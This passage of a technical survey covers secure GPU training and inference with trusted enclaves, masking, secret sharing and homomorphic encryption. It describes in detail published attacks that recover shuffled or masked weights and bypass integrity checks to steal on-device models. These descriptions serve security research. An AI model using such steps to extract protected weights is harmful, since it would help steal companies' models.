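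The accuracy test used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. After 100 passes through the data, accuracy differed from unprotected training by less than one percentage point. VGG16 lacks the normalization layers that keep values within range, so DarKnight had to rescale its inputs and weights whenever they grew too large.

### Goten: hiding the weights as well

*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) is designed to hide the model as well as the data from the GPUs. It uses three servers, S₀, S₁ and S₂, whose operators must not share what they see. Competing cloud companies or well-known institutions could run them. S₀ and S₁ each have an SGX enclave and a GPU, while S₂ only supplies random numbers and their products. The two enclaves hold the same data and weights and run the same training program from the same random seeds, so both always arrive at the same next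 step.

Suppose the enclaves need the product ab, where a and b can be activations, errors or weights. Goten adapts a protocol that Donald Beaver published in 1991:

1. S₂'s GPU draws random u and v from seeds that the enclaves also know, computes z = uv and sends z to both enclaves.
2. The enclaves compute e = a − u and f = b − v. They also split both factors at random, so that a = a₀ + a₁ and b = b₀ + b₁.
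3. The GPU in S₀ receives a₀, b₀, e and f, and returns c₀ = a₀f + eb₀.
4. The GPU in S₁ receives a₁, b₁, e and f, and returns c₁ = a₁f + eb₁ − ef.
5. The enclaves add z + c₀ + c₁ = uv + af + eb − ef = ab.

Modulo 101, let a = 3, b = 5, u = 40 and v = 70, with a₀ = 20 and b₀ = 50. Then z = 73, c₀ = 82 and c₁ = 62. The sum z + c₀ + c₁ is 217, which is 15 modulo 101, the product ab.

Neither factor has to be public or known in advance, so the same protocol can compute xW in the forward pass and both xᵀδ and δWᵀ in the backward pass. Each GPU receives only values that look random, but any two servers could undo the masking. S₀ and S₁ could add a₀ and a₁, and S₂ could add its u to the e that either of the others holds. The enclaves do not prevent this, because each host sees what its GPU receives. Goten's protocol also has no equivalent of DarKnight's check on the GPUs' results and assumes that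 the servers follow the instructions.

### Fixed-point arithmetic in Goten

Both systems need modular integers for their masks, and Goten derives how this limits the size of the values. As in Slalom, the GPUs work in double precision, which is exact for integers up to 2⁵³. Suppose the true values are at most p in size, the modulus is q, and each result adds up k products. The masked sums are then exact if q²k < 2⁵³, and the true sums fit within the modulus if p²k < q, which together require p⁴k³ < 2⁵³. With k = 1, the values could have 13 bits. With values up to 128, roughly the range of an 8-bit number, k can be at most about 320, but it can reach thousands in a real network. Goten uses 8 bits anyway, so presumably real sums stay well below the worst case.

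At every step, Goten finds the largest value in each weight matrix and each input and picks a scale to fit it, so that 8 bits are enough. It rounds up or down at random, which avoids a systematic error. The enclaves keep the master copy of the weights in floating point and convert them only for the linear layers.

### Goten's results and the cost of its traffic

Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with Goten, which processed 196,733 images an hour. That was 6.84 times as fast as their baseline, which trained the network in an SGX enclave without a GPU and processed 28,800 images an hour. Falcon, which uses three servers and cryptography without enclaves, had processed 1,482 images an hour on VGG-16, a network that needs at most twice the computation of VGG-11.

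Part of Goten's gain over the enclave baseline came from faster work on the CPU. Both systems ran the non-linear layers there, but Goten ran them 8 times as fast. Ng and colleagues attribute this largely to better management of SGX's roughly 90 MB of usable memory. A CPU-only system could adopt some of the same improvements, and newer enclaves no longer have such a small limit. The cloud servers used in the tests had V100 GPUs but no working SGX hardware, so Ng and colleagues timed the enclave work on a desktop computer.

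Goten reached 85% accuracy 10.8 times as fast as the baseline and 89% accuracy 4.9 times as fast. The baseline reached 90% within 200 passes through the data, but Goten did not, probably because it used coarser numbers. On images of breast tissue, Goten reached 86% accuracy at detecting a common form of cancer after about 47 minutes of training.

Because the servers must exchange the results of every linear operation, Goten needs a connection of at least 100 megabits per second to run faster than the enclave alone. Its speed-up levels off at about 8 times at 10 gigabits per second. The traffic would be a much greater burden for a large language model. Four copies of every result cross the network, because z goes to two enclaves and S₀ and S₁ send each other their results. The gradient of a weight matrix is as large as the matrix, so for a model with 7 billion weights, the gradients alone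 would require sending 28 billion numbers per update, or 84 GB at three bytes each.

### Later systems and language models

*Tempo* (Xu and Fang, 2024) is designed for a customer who owns both the data and the model. It hides the weights without assuming that servers do not collude. The enclave shuffles the rows and columns of the two matrices to be multiplied and multiplies them by secret factors. It then undoes both steps in the result and applies Freivalds' check. Training a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network with attention, was on average 4.37 times as fast as in the enclave alone. But the protection is weaker than a fresh mask, because zeros stay zeros. Tempo also uses the same shuffle and factors for a layer during a full pass through the training data, so dividing the entries of one disguised batch by those of another gives the ratios of the true values.

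For language models, fine-tuning is a more realistic target than training from scratch. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to W. Because W is fixed, rW stays valid throughout training and there is no need to compute the gradient of W. The enclave can train the small matrices itself.

Masked fine-tuning of this kind exists, but using a GPU made it only slightly faster. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework For Large Language Model*, fine-tuned ChatGLM-6B on five medical datasets. An SGX enclave held the LoRA matrices, computed the non-linear steps and sent masked activations to a GPU. One training example took 17.06 seconds, compared with 17.92 seconds entirely in a TEE and 0.48 seconds without protection. Average accuracy was 69.0%,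 compared with 69.5% for the unprotected version.

Huang and colleagues attribute the slowness to masking and to transfers between the enclave and the GPU. The way they compute attention must also contribute, since the GPU multiplies masked queries by masked keys, and removing both masks then takes three more matrix products of the same size. The masked data are also 16-bit floating-point numbers, so the masking cannot give the perfect secrecy of Slalom's modular masks. Huang and colleagues' faster alternative, which took 4.33 seconds per example, runs the last four layers in a server's TEE and the earlier layers on the customer's own machine.

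*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using secret matrices instead of fresh masks. The TEE sends XR and R⁻¹W to the GPU, and R cancels when the GPU multiplies them. On WebQuestions, a question-answering test, the largest model scored 32.6% with an orthogonal R and 32.4% without protection, but 0% with an arbitrary random R, because rounding errors built up. However, an orthogonal R preserves the lengths of the token vectors and the angles between them, so the GPU can calculate both. And because R cancels, the untrusted GPU computes unmasked queries, keys and values. The experiments used a second GPU to stand in for the TEE, so they do not show how fast the method would run on protected hardware.

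Other recent work moves away from masked training. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) replaces the masks with encryption that lets the server compute on the data, while the client trains the LoRA matrices. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an untrusted GPU computes gradients and a TEE recomputes a random sample of them, so an auditor can trust that training followed the rules of differential privacy. *Maverick* (2026) uses one-time masks with a large language model, but only for inference. Its fastest mode prepares the masks before the request arrives, which again requires weights that do not change.

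## TEESlice, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak: hiding weights from a device's owner

Slalom and DarKnight send the weights to the GPU in plaintext, so they cannot protect a model that a company installs on a customer's phone, car or office server. In this setting the weights are the only secret, and the customer is the attacker. The customer controls the whole machine, including the GPU, except for a TEE in the CPU that the customer cannot read. A GPU with its own TEE would avoid the problem, but few machines outside data centres have one.

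Even if the weights stay hidden, the device's owner can query the model and train a copy on its answers. Researchers call query-only access *black-box* access, and access to the weights *white-box* access. The schemes described here aim to limit the owner to black-box access. However, the owner can often start from a close approximation of the hidden weights, because many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public one, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly.

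### Keeping only part of the network in the TEE

Running the whole network in the TEE hides all the weights but gives up the GPU's speed. *Partitioning* keeps the most sensitive part in the TEE and runs the rest on the GPU, on the assumption that the exposed part reveals little by itself. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested this assumption on five schemes, using the settings recommended in each scheme's paper.

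DarkneTZ hides the network's last layer, Serdab hides the first four, and Magnitude hides the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values. Soter hides a random 20% of the layers and multiplies the other layers' weights by secret numbers. *ShadowNet* (2020) keeps only the non-linear steps in the TEE. It sends the linear layers to the GPU with shuffled and rescaled weights, and adds a random mask to the layers' inputs.

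The attacker works out the network's architecture and downloads a public model of the same design. They overwrite its weights with those they find on the GPU, so only the hidden parts keep their public values. They then query the protected model and train the copy on the answers, using less than 1% as much data as the original training set. For ShadowNet, the attacker also recovered 95% of the scrambled weights by comparing them with the public model.

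Zhang and colleagues also tried *membership inference*, in which the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. They assumed that the protected model returns only a label, as the models in all 24 Android apps they checked did. The stolen copy also gives a confidence score for each label, which the attacker can use to make the guess.

The table gives the attacker's accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy with black-box access. Each figure is an average over three image-recognition networks and four datasets.

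| Scheme | Model stealing | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Serdab | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Magnitude | 3.91× | 1.25× |
| Soter | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| ShadowNet | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| TEESlice | 1.23× | 1.00× |

For a ResNet18 trained on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100, the attacker's copy reached 15.4% accuracy with black-box access and 81.6% with all the weights. Against the five older schemes, it reached between 70% and 79%. Hiding a layer probably protects the model so little because the public model already contains a similar layer, which the attacker can adapt with a little training.

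Moving more of the network into the TEE would help, but the amount needed varies unpredictably. In tests that placed the last layers of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, in the TEE, model stealing fell to the black-box level on two of the datasets only when the TEE held the entire network. On the other two, only 39% of the computation had to be in the TEE. A developer would have to attack each new model to find a safe setting.

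Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the order of steps in older schemes, which divide the network only after private data have influenced all its weights. Their system, TEESlice, divides it before training on private data. It takes a public pre-trained network as a fixed *backbone* and attaches extra pieces, called *slices*, and only the slices learn from private data. On the device, the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers, whose weights are already public, while the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear steps. Small slices run faster but may not learn the task, so TEESlice trains large ones and then prunes them as much as it can while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

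TEESlice had less than a tenth of the overhead of the earlier partitioning schemes, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Membership inference did no better than chance. Model stealing came close to the black-box level on average, though not in every case. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy reached 30.9%, compared with 14.6% for black-box access and 93.0% without protection. TEESlice's main limitation is that it can't protect a network that already exists, because the developer has to start from a public model and train it in this form.

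### Scrambled weights in TransLinkGuard and Soter

Other schemes send all the large matrices to the GPU but disguise them first. The simplest disguise is to shuffle the rows in a secret order. In the earlier example, with x = (3, 5) and W = [[2, 1], [4, 3]], the product xW is (26, 18). Swapping the two rows of W gives [[4, 3], [2, 1]], and multiplying x by this matrix gives the wrong answer, (22, 14). If the TEE also swaps the entries of x to get (5, 3), the result is (26, 18) again. The shuffled weights are useless to someone who doesn't know the order, and a matrix with 4,096 rows has far too many possible orders to try them all.

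TransLinkGuard, a 2024 design for transformers, uses this idea but rarely involves the TEE. In a Llama model, as Saini and colleagues describe it, the activations enter each layer in a secret order π, and the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values have their rows in the same order. The two shuffles cancel, so the GPU can compute attention without the TEE. The next matrix puts the activations back into the order π before they enter the *feed-forward block*, a group of linear layers that processes each token separately. The last matrix of this block, W₃, has its rows in a different secret order, ρ.

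The activations a that reach W₃ are in their normal order, so the TEE has to shuffle them. It first adds a random mask m and returns (a + m)ρ, because the owner could compare an unmasked aρ with a and work out the shuffle ρ. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled W₃ and gets (a + m)W₃. The TEE subtracts mW₃ and puts the result into the secret order of the next layer. The calculation is the same as in Slalom, but here the mask hides the shuffle instead of the user's data.

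As in Slalom, the TEE needs a new correction mW₃ for every new mask m. In LLaMA-3 8B, W₃ has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns and takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers. On the SGX server that Saini and colleagues used, multiplying a mask by W₃ took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token for all 32 layers. It is much faster to store K random vectors with their corrections. For each new mask, the TEE draws K random coefficients, multiplies each stored vector by its coefficient, and adds the results. Combining the stored corrections with the same coefficients gives mW₃. With K = 10, this takes 0.7 MB and 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

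Soter uses ten stored vectors to check the GPU's computation, because the device's owner could alter it to get around a safety filter. The TEE has the correct output for each vector. It combines the vectors at random into a test input, shuffles this among the real activations and sends them all to the GPU. Because the layer is linear, the correct output for the test input is the same combination of the ten known outputs. If the GPU returns anything else, the TEE stops. TSQP, a 2025 scheme for networks with low-precision weights, uses the same check. Both schemes rely on the owner being unable to tell test inputs from real ones.

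### How stored masks reveal the secret shuffle

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that masks made from stored vectors are insecure. Every mask is a combination of the same K vectors, whatever coefficients the TEE chooses, so it lies in the K-dimensional subspace they span. After enough observations, the owner knows this subspace and can filter out any mask.

Suppose the activations have four entries and the TEE stores K = 2 vectors. After the secret shuffle ρ, these become (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2, 1), but the owner doesn't know either of them. Since the owner controls the GPU, they can send the TEE any activations they like. They begin by sending zeros twice, so the TEE returns nothing but two shuffled masks, say

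(3, 5, 13, 11) and (2, 1, 4, 5).

All other masks are combinations of these two. The owner solves for vectors that are perpendicular to both, such as c = (1, 2, −1, 0) and d = (2, 1, 0, −1). The first mask's dot product with c is 3 + 10 − 13 = 0, and with d it is 6 + 5 − 11 = 0. Every future mask will also give zero with both vectors.

To find out where ρ moves the first entry, the owner sends (1, 0, 0, 0). The TEE adds a new mask and returns (4, 7, 19, 15). The product with c is 4 + 14 − 19 = −1, and the product with d is 8 + 7 − 15 = 0. The mask contributes nothing to either product, so both values come from the 1 the owner sent. The third position is the only one where c has −1 and d has 0, so ρ must have moved the 1 there. The owner repeats this for the other entries until they know all of ρ.

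In general, the owner needs at least K observations to find the subspace, then one query for each entry. They don't need to know K, because they can keep collecting masks until new ones stop adding directions. In the tests, the attack always failed with fewer than K observations and always succeeded once it had enough. Once the owner knows ρ, they can unshuffle W₃. The same procedure reveals the order that the TEE applies for the next layer, which lets the owner recover that layer's other matrices, and so on through the model.

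| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At these speeds, recovering all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours, and the 126 layers of the 405B model about nine days. These times are for a single processor thread, and the work is easy to divide among many. The recovered 8B model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the TEE.

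Soter's check fails for the same reason, and the owner can learn the subspace by observing two separate sets of batches and calculating which directions occur in both. The real activations differ between the sets, while the test inputs always lie in the same ten-dimensional space. The owner can then recognize test inputs, process them correctly and tamper with everything else.

Using a different random subset of the stored vectors each time only increases the number of observations the owner needs. Storing more vectors slows the attack proportionally, but a small TEE has little memory for them. For LLaMA-3 8B, 128 MB holds at most about 56 vectors per layer.

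Fresh masks stop the attack, but they made the system 37 to 55 times slower. With eight requests at once, it produced 0.5 tokens per second instead of 18.6. The TEE could prepare fresh masks in advance, as in Slalom. The corrections for W₃ would take up only about half a megabyte per token, but at the measured speed the TEE would need over two seconds of idle time to prepare for each token.

Saini and colleagues attacked simulations of the two protocols. Their result is stronger for Soter because it does store ten vectors. For TransLinkGuard, they argue that a large model would be too slow without stored masks, but a version with fresh masks would withstand this attack. The attack on the shuffle also requires the owner to send false activations, which an honest-but-curious attacker would not do but someone who owns the GPU could.

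### ArrowCloak and the direction its masks share

If the protected model was fine-tuned from a public one, the device's owner may not need to attack the masks. Shuffling a weight matrix's column vectors changes their positions and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions, and fine-tuning changes the directions only a little. The owner can therefore compare each scrambled column with the public model's columns and pick the one closest in direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues introduced this attack, ArrowMatch, in *Game of Arrows* (2025). After matching the columns, ArrowMatch uses labelled answers from the protected model to adjust their lengths.

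The same paper proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions as well. The TEE combines the columns of W in random proportions to get a secret vector v. It then replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and shuffles the columns. To correct the GPU's result for an input x, the TEE computes the single product x·v, multiplies it by each qᵢ and subtracts. It then undoes the scaling and the shuffle. For BERT-base, a small language model, this takes only 0.2% of the arithmetic needed to multiply by the protected matrices in the TEE. ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch to nearly the black-box level.

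*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak's masks resemble stored masks with K = 1, except that they cover the weights instead of the activations. It adds a different multiple of the same vector v to each column of the weight matrix. If v pointed along the third axis, for example, the masks would change only the third entry of each column, and an attacker could ignore that entry and match the columns by the others.

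To find v in the general case, the attack subtracts the average column from every column and computes a *singular value decomposition*, which gives the direction in which the columns vary most. Because v is a sum of many columns, it is usually much longer than any one of them, so the masks account for most of the variation. In the three models that Liu and colleagues measured, the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one. The attack removes this direction from both the scrambled and the public columns and finds the best one-to-one match between them. For each column, it then estimates pᵢ and the size of the mask, subtracts the mask and divides by pᵢ. The recovered column keeps nearly all the changes from fine-tuning because the attack uses the public column only to estimate these two numbers.

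Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six models for classification, image segmentation and image generation, and recovered the positions of 99.92 to 100% of the columns. The three reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.4 to 99.5% of inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The two image generators matched the originals less closely, differing in details such as backgrounds. The attack took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base and, unlike ArrowMatch, needed no queries or training data.

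The attack requires the public model that the protected model came from. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained GPT-2 instead, they matched only 0.09% of the columns. A company that trains its model from scratch and never publishes it would not be exposed to this attack.

ArrowCloak also had a mathematical argument for its security, based on *Learning with Errors*, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Much of modern cryptography relies on this problem being hard. ArrowCloak's designers rewrote their scheme in a similar form, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. Liu and colleagues point out that this argument goes in the wrong direction, because a proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors. The equations would also have to be random and independent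 of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the fine-tuned weights. When they built a test model whose errors had the required bell-shaped distribution, the attack still matched 99.9% of the columns.

An obvious fix is to use r secret vectors instead of one, so that the masks span an r-dimensional space. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, whose activations have 768 entries, using the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

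| Secret vectors r | Copy agrees with the original | TEE arithmetic, relative to doing the multiplications there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With 512 vectors, the attack still matched nearly all the columns but could no longer separate the weights from the masks. Its copy of the model agreed with the original about as often as random guessing would. However, the TEE was then doing as much arithmetic as if it had multiplied by the matrices itself, so there was no reason to use the GPU.

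### Why changing the keys can help the attacker

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September 2026 that the weakness goes well beyond ArrowCloak. They found that the weight disguises of seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, Soter and TSQP, are all special cases of

(W + S + L)DΠ.

Here S changes a few entries, L adds masks that lie in a low-dimensional space, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. None of these operations combines the original columns, so each scrambled column still comes from a single original column and keeps most of that column's direction.

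Many schemes change their secret keys regularly, but each change gives the owner another disguised version of the same weights. The Collapse attack by Zhou and colleagues uses four such versions. It first identifies corresponding columns by testing whether groups of columns from two versions span fewer dimensions than unrelated columns would. It then finds the directions the masks share and removes them. Finally, it matches the columns to the public model, uses public values to replace the entries that S appears to have changed, and trains the copy on a small amount of data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing keys more often can make a model easier to steal.

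Collapse worked about equally well against five published schemes and the combined formula. Across four models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the copies averaged 90.0 to 90.6% accuracy on classification tasks. The average was 91.1% with full access to the weights and 62.5% with black-box access.

TransLinkGuard was one of the five, with an average of 90.6%. Zhou and colleagues attacked only its shuffled weights, without needing to attack the masks on its activations. Fresh masks alone would therefore not protect a TransLinkGuard model derived from a public one. The attack by Saini and colleagues works without a public model, so it also threatens companies that trained their models from scratch.

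### Defences that remain

Matching columns to a public model achieves nothing against TEESlice, because the weights on its GPU are already public. For schemes that put private weights on the GPU, Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns. Their design makes each scrambled column a weighted sum of two original ones, mixes the rows in the same way, and keeps the masks of the earlier schemes. With this design, Collapse averaged 62.2%, close to the black-box level, but it still reached 66.9% for one small language model on a task where black-box access gave 51.2%.

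These results come from the original version of Collapse, which looks for columns that the new scheme no longer exposes. Zhou and colleagues did not adapt the attack to the mixing and say they cannot claim general security. The prototype was also slow, taking 903 milliseconds to run one transformer layer of BERT-base. The GPU's computation took about 5 milliseconds, and most of the rest went to transferring data and undoing the disguise in the TEE. ArrowCloak took about as long in the same unoptimized setup.

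GroupCover, a 2024 scheme, also mixes weight vectors, but it groups them by how close they are to one another. Zhou and colleagues note that the public weights could help an attacker guess these groups.

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes ConvShatter, a method for disguising the weights of image-recognition networks. These weights form *kernels*, small grids of numbers that the network slides across an image. For each layer, ConvShatter generates several random kernels, combines some of them in secret proportions and subtracts the combination from every real kernel. The GPU receives the altered kernels along with the random ones, some of which are decoys that don't affect the result. ConvShatter also shuffles the order of the kernels and of the input channels. The TEE stores which random kernels were combined and in what proportions, so it can add their contribution back to the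 GPU's results.

In tests on small images, ConvShatter lowered the attacker's accuracy to 0.56 times the black-box level, compared with 1.14 times for GroupCover and 1.95 times for ShadowNet. The ratio below one mainly shows that the tested attack was unsuitable, since an attacker could ignore the exposed weights and match the black-box level. ConvShatter ran AlexNet at about 71% of the speed of the same TEE and GPU without the disguise, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

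Zheng and colleagues tested ConvShatter against query-based copying, comparison of directions, detection of decoys and fine-tuning. They didn't test it against the attacks on stored masks or low-rank structure, and their published algorithm seems vulnerable to both. It subtracts the same combination from every kernel in a layer, so subtracting the layer's average kernel, the first step of the attack by Liu and colleagues, would cancel that combination completely. An attacker would still have to undo the shuffles. The algorithm also prepares a single random mask for the activations and stores its effect on each layer. Reusing that mask would be as unsafe as it is in Slalom.

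MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues published in July 2026, also sends masked weights to untrusted GPUs. They independently found a flaw in ArrowCloak's security argument. Liu and colleagues discussed MOSAIC but did not attack it. In a comparison in *Maverick*, MOSAIC's masked weights took up about 290 GB and needed three H200s, which are large data-centre GPUs, in addition to a trusted GPU. The untrusted GPUs spent 479 milliseconds on each token, which makes the scheme impractical for a phone or a car.

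## CryptGPU: cryptography without trusted hardware

Slalom, Goten and the schemes for hiding weights all use a TEE to add and remove masks and to compute the non-linear steps on readable data, so their users have to trust the company that made the processor. Two branches of cryptography don't need a TEE. *Secure multi-party computation* divides the work among several servers, none of which ever holds readable data. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a single server compute on encrypted data.

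### Calculating with shares

CryptGPU uses a form of multi-party computation based on *secret sharing*. To share a number x among three servers, its owner picks x₁ and x₂ at random and chooses x₃ so that x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = x in modular arithmetic. Server 1 gets x₁ and x₂, server 2 gets x₂ and x₃, and server 3 gets x₃ and x₁. Any two shares are random numbers, so a single server learns nothing about x. But two servers that pool their data have all three shares and can add them to recover x.

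Adding two shared numbers is easy, because each server adds the shares it holds and sends no messages. Modulo 101, with x = 3 and y = 5:

| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20 | 50 | 34 | 3 |
| y | 60 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| x + y | 80 | 80 | 50 | 8 |

Multiplying is harder, because (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) consists of nine products. Each server can compute three of them from its own shares:

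- Server 1: x₁y₁ + x₂y₁ + x₁y₂ = 4,800, or 53.
- Server 2: x₂y₂ + x₃y₂ + x₂y₃ = 3,320, or 88.
- Server 3: x₃y₃ + x₁y₃ + x₃y₁ = 2,904, or 76.

The sum is 217, or 15 modulo 101, which is the product xy. Each server now has only one share of the result and needs a second one for the next multiplication. The servers first add random numbers that add up to 0 modulo 101, such as 10, 25 and 66, to their shares, which gives 63, 12 and 41. Each server then sends its new share to a neighbour. Without the random numbers, the neighbour could combine the share it receives with its own and learn how x and y are related.

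The same method works for matrices. The servers exchange only the finished entries of the result, however many multiplications went into each.

### How CryptGPU uses the GPU

*CryptGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) gives each of the three servers a GPU and runs the whole calculation on the GPUs. The weights are secret-shared, like the data, so no server can read either. The arithmetic is modulo 2⁶⁴ because 64-bit integers wrap around at that value automatically. Reducing numbers modulo a prime, as Slalom does, took the GPU about 40 times as long as adding them.

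The fast matrix routines in NVIDIA's libraries worked only on floating-point numbers, and a 64-bit floating-point number has about 52 bits for its digits, too few for a 64-bit share. CryptGPU therefore cuts each share into four 16-bit blocks, multiplies the blocks and reassembles the result. The same trick in decimal, modulo 100, would compute 47 × 36 as

100·(4×3) + 10·(4×6 + 7×3) + 7×6 = 1,200 + 450 + 42.

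The first term is a multiple of 100 and drops out, and the other two give 492, which is 92 modulo 100. Four blocks give 16 pairs, of which six drop out and ten remain. A product of two 16-bit blocks has at most 32 bits, so the GPU can add about a million of them before the sum exceeds 52 bits. Three blocks of 22 bits would need fewer multiplications, but the GPU could add only about 256 products before reaching that limit. Each server computes three products of shares, so it performs 30 floating-point matrix multiplications instead of one. The GPU runs many of them in parallel, which reduces the added time.

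CryptGPU converts fractions to integers as Slalom does, but multiplies them by 2²⁰ instead of 2⁸. The product of two such integers carries a factor of 2⁴⁰, and the servers need two rounds of messages to divide it by 2²⁰.

Non-linear steps are difficult because no server can determine whether a shared number x is negative. The sign is the top bit of x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so the servers add the shares in binary, using XOR and AND operations that don't reveal the bits. They must exchange messages for each AND but not for XOR. They then use the shared sign bit to replace x with zero if it is negative and keep it otherwise. For 256,000 values, this took 0.12 seconds on GPUs and 2 seconds on CPUs.

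Training also needs softmax, which involves exponentials and division. CryptGPU replaces eˣ with (1 + x/512)⁵¹², which takes nine squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.3675 instead of 0.3679. To find 1/y, it starts from a guess z and repeatedly computes 2z − yz². With y = 4 and z = 0.2, the first two results are 0.24 and 0.2496, approaching the exact value of 0.25.

### The cost of three servers

Tan and colleagues used three Amazon servers, each with a V100 GPU, and compared them with one unprotected GPU. The inference times are for one ImageNet image, and the training times are for one batch of smaller images.

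| Task | CryptGPU | Unprotected GPU | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, AlexNet | 1.52 s | 0.0013 s | 0.24 GB |
| Inference, VGG16 | 9.44 s | 0.0024 s | 2.75 GB |
| Inference, ResNet-152 | 25.77 s | 0.031 s | 6.56 GB |
| Training, AlexNet, 128 pictures | 11.30 s | 0.0099 s | 6.98 GB |
| Training, VGG16, 8 pictures | 13.89 s | 0.0086 s | 7.59 GB |

CryptGPU thus took roughly 800 to 4,000 times as long as the unprotected GPU. A hundred passes through 100,000 pictures with AlexNet would take about ten days and 545 terabytes of traffic, compared with 13 minutes on the unprotected GPU. Falcon, the CPU-based system, would need over a year. CryptGPU hardly reduced accuracy, and on 100 ImageNet pictures, three ResNets were as accurate as their unprotected versions.

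CryptGPU assumes that all three servers follow the protocol and that an attacker can read the data on at most one of them. Tan and colleagues suggest using three independent cloud providers, but they ran their tests on servers in a single Amazon region, where a message took 0.2 milliseconds. Servers run by different companies would probably be farther apart, and each sign test needs several rounds of messages, so real deployments could be slower than the table shows.

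### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts the prompt, one server computes on the ciphertext, and only the client can decrypt the answer. The language-model systems below use a scheme called CKKS, whose security rests on a variant of Learning with Errors. In simplified form, a message m becomes the pair (a, m + e − a·s), where s is the client's secret key, a is random and e is a small random error. Someone who knows s can add a·s to the second part and get m + e, which is close enough to m. If the server adds two such pairs, the result decrypts to the sum of the messages. Multiplication takes more work and uses up part of the ciphertext's capacity. When it runs out, the server has to refresh the ciphertext with a slow operation called *bootstrapping*.

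CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate the numbers packed into a ciphertext, so polynomials must approximate every non-linear step. A wider input range requires a higher-degree polynomial, and therefore more multiplications and bootstrapping. This is a problem for language models, because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shrinks these outliers by putting fixed extra tokens before the prompt and by rotating the activation vectors, which spreads each large value over many entries.

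Encrypted data also take up much more space. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that sending the data for 1,024 tokens takes about 2 MB in plaintext and about 1.3 GB encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the weights of Llama 3 8B take up 112 TB when encoded for use with ciphertexts. Exploiting repetition in the encoding compresses them to 982 GB, but they still have to stream from CPU memory to the GPUs during the calculation.

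### Results for language models

With secret sharing, GPUs can run a small language model on a short text in seconds. *FuseFSS* (2026) tested BERT-large, a model of about 340 million parameters that analyses text instead of generating it, on two servers with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU each. A 128-token input took 3.0 seconds and 2.4 GB of traffic, compared with 4.0 seconds and 2.8 GB for Sigma, the best earlier system of this kind. Both use *function secret sharing*, in which the servers receive keys that let them evaluate steps such as comparisons with few messages. In FuseFSS, the keys for a single input take up 37 GB, and the 3.0 seconds exclude the time to generate them. PUMA, an earlier multi-party system, ran the larger 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in five minutes, according to its paper's title.

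The results with homomorphic encryption cover larger models. Jayashankar and colleagues measured the prefill of a 128-token prompt, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) roughly halved their best time by automatically planning how to divide the work among GPUs. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran all the layers on a single GPU. For decode, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) presents a KV cache that stays encrypted.

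| Source | Model | Task | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 43 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Prefill, 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Prefill, 4,096 tokens, last 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s |
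| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | One generated token | 8 RTX 4090 | 33 s |
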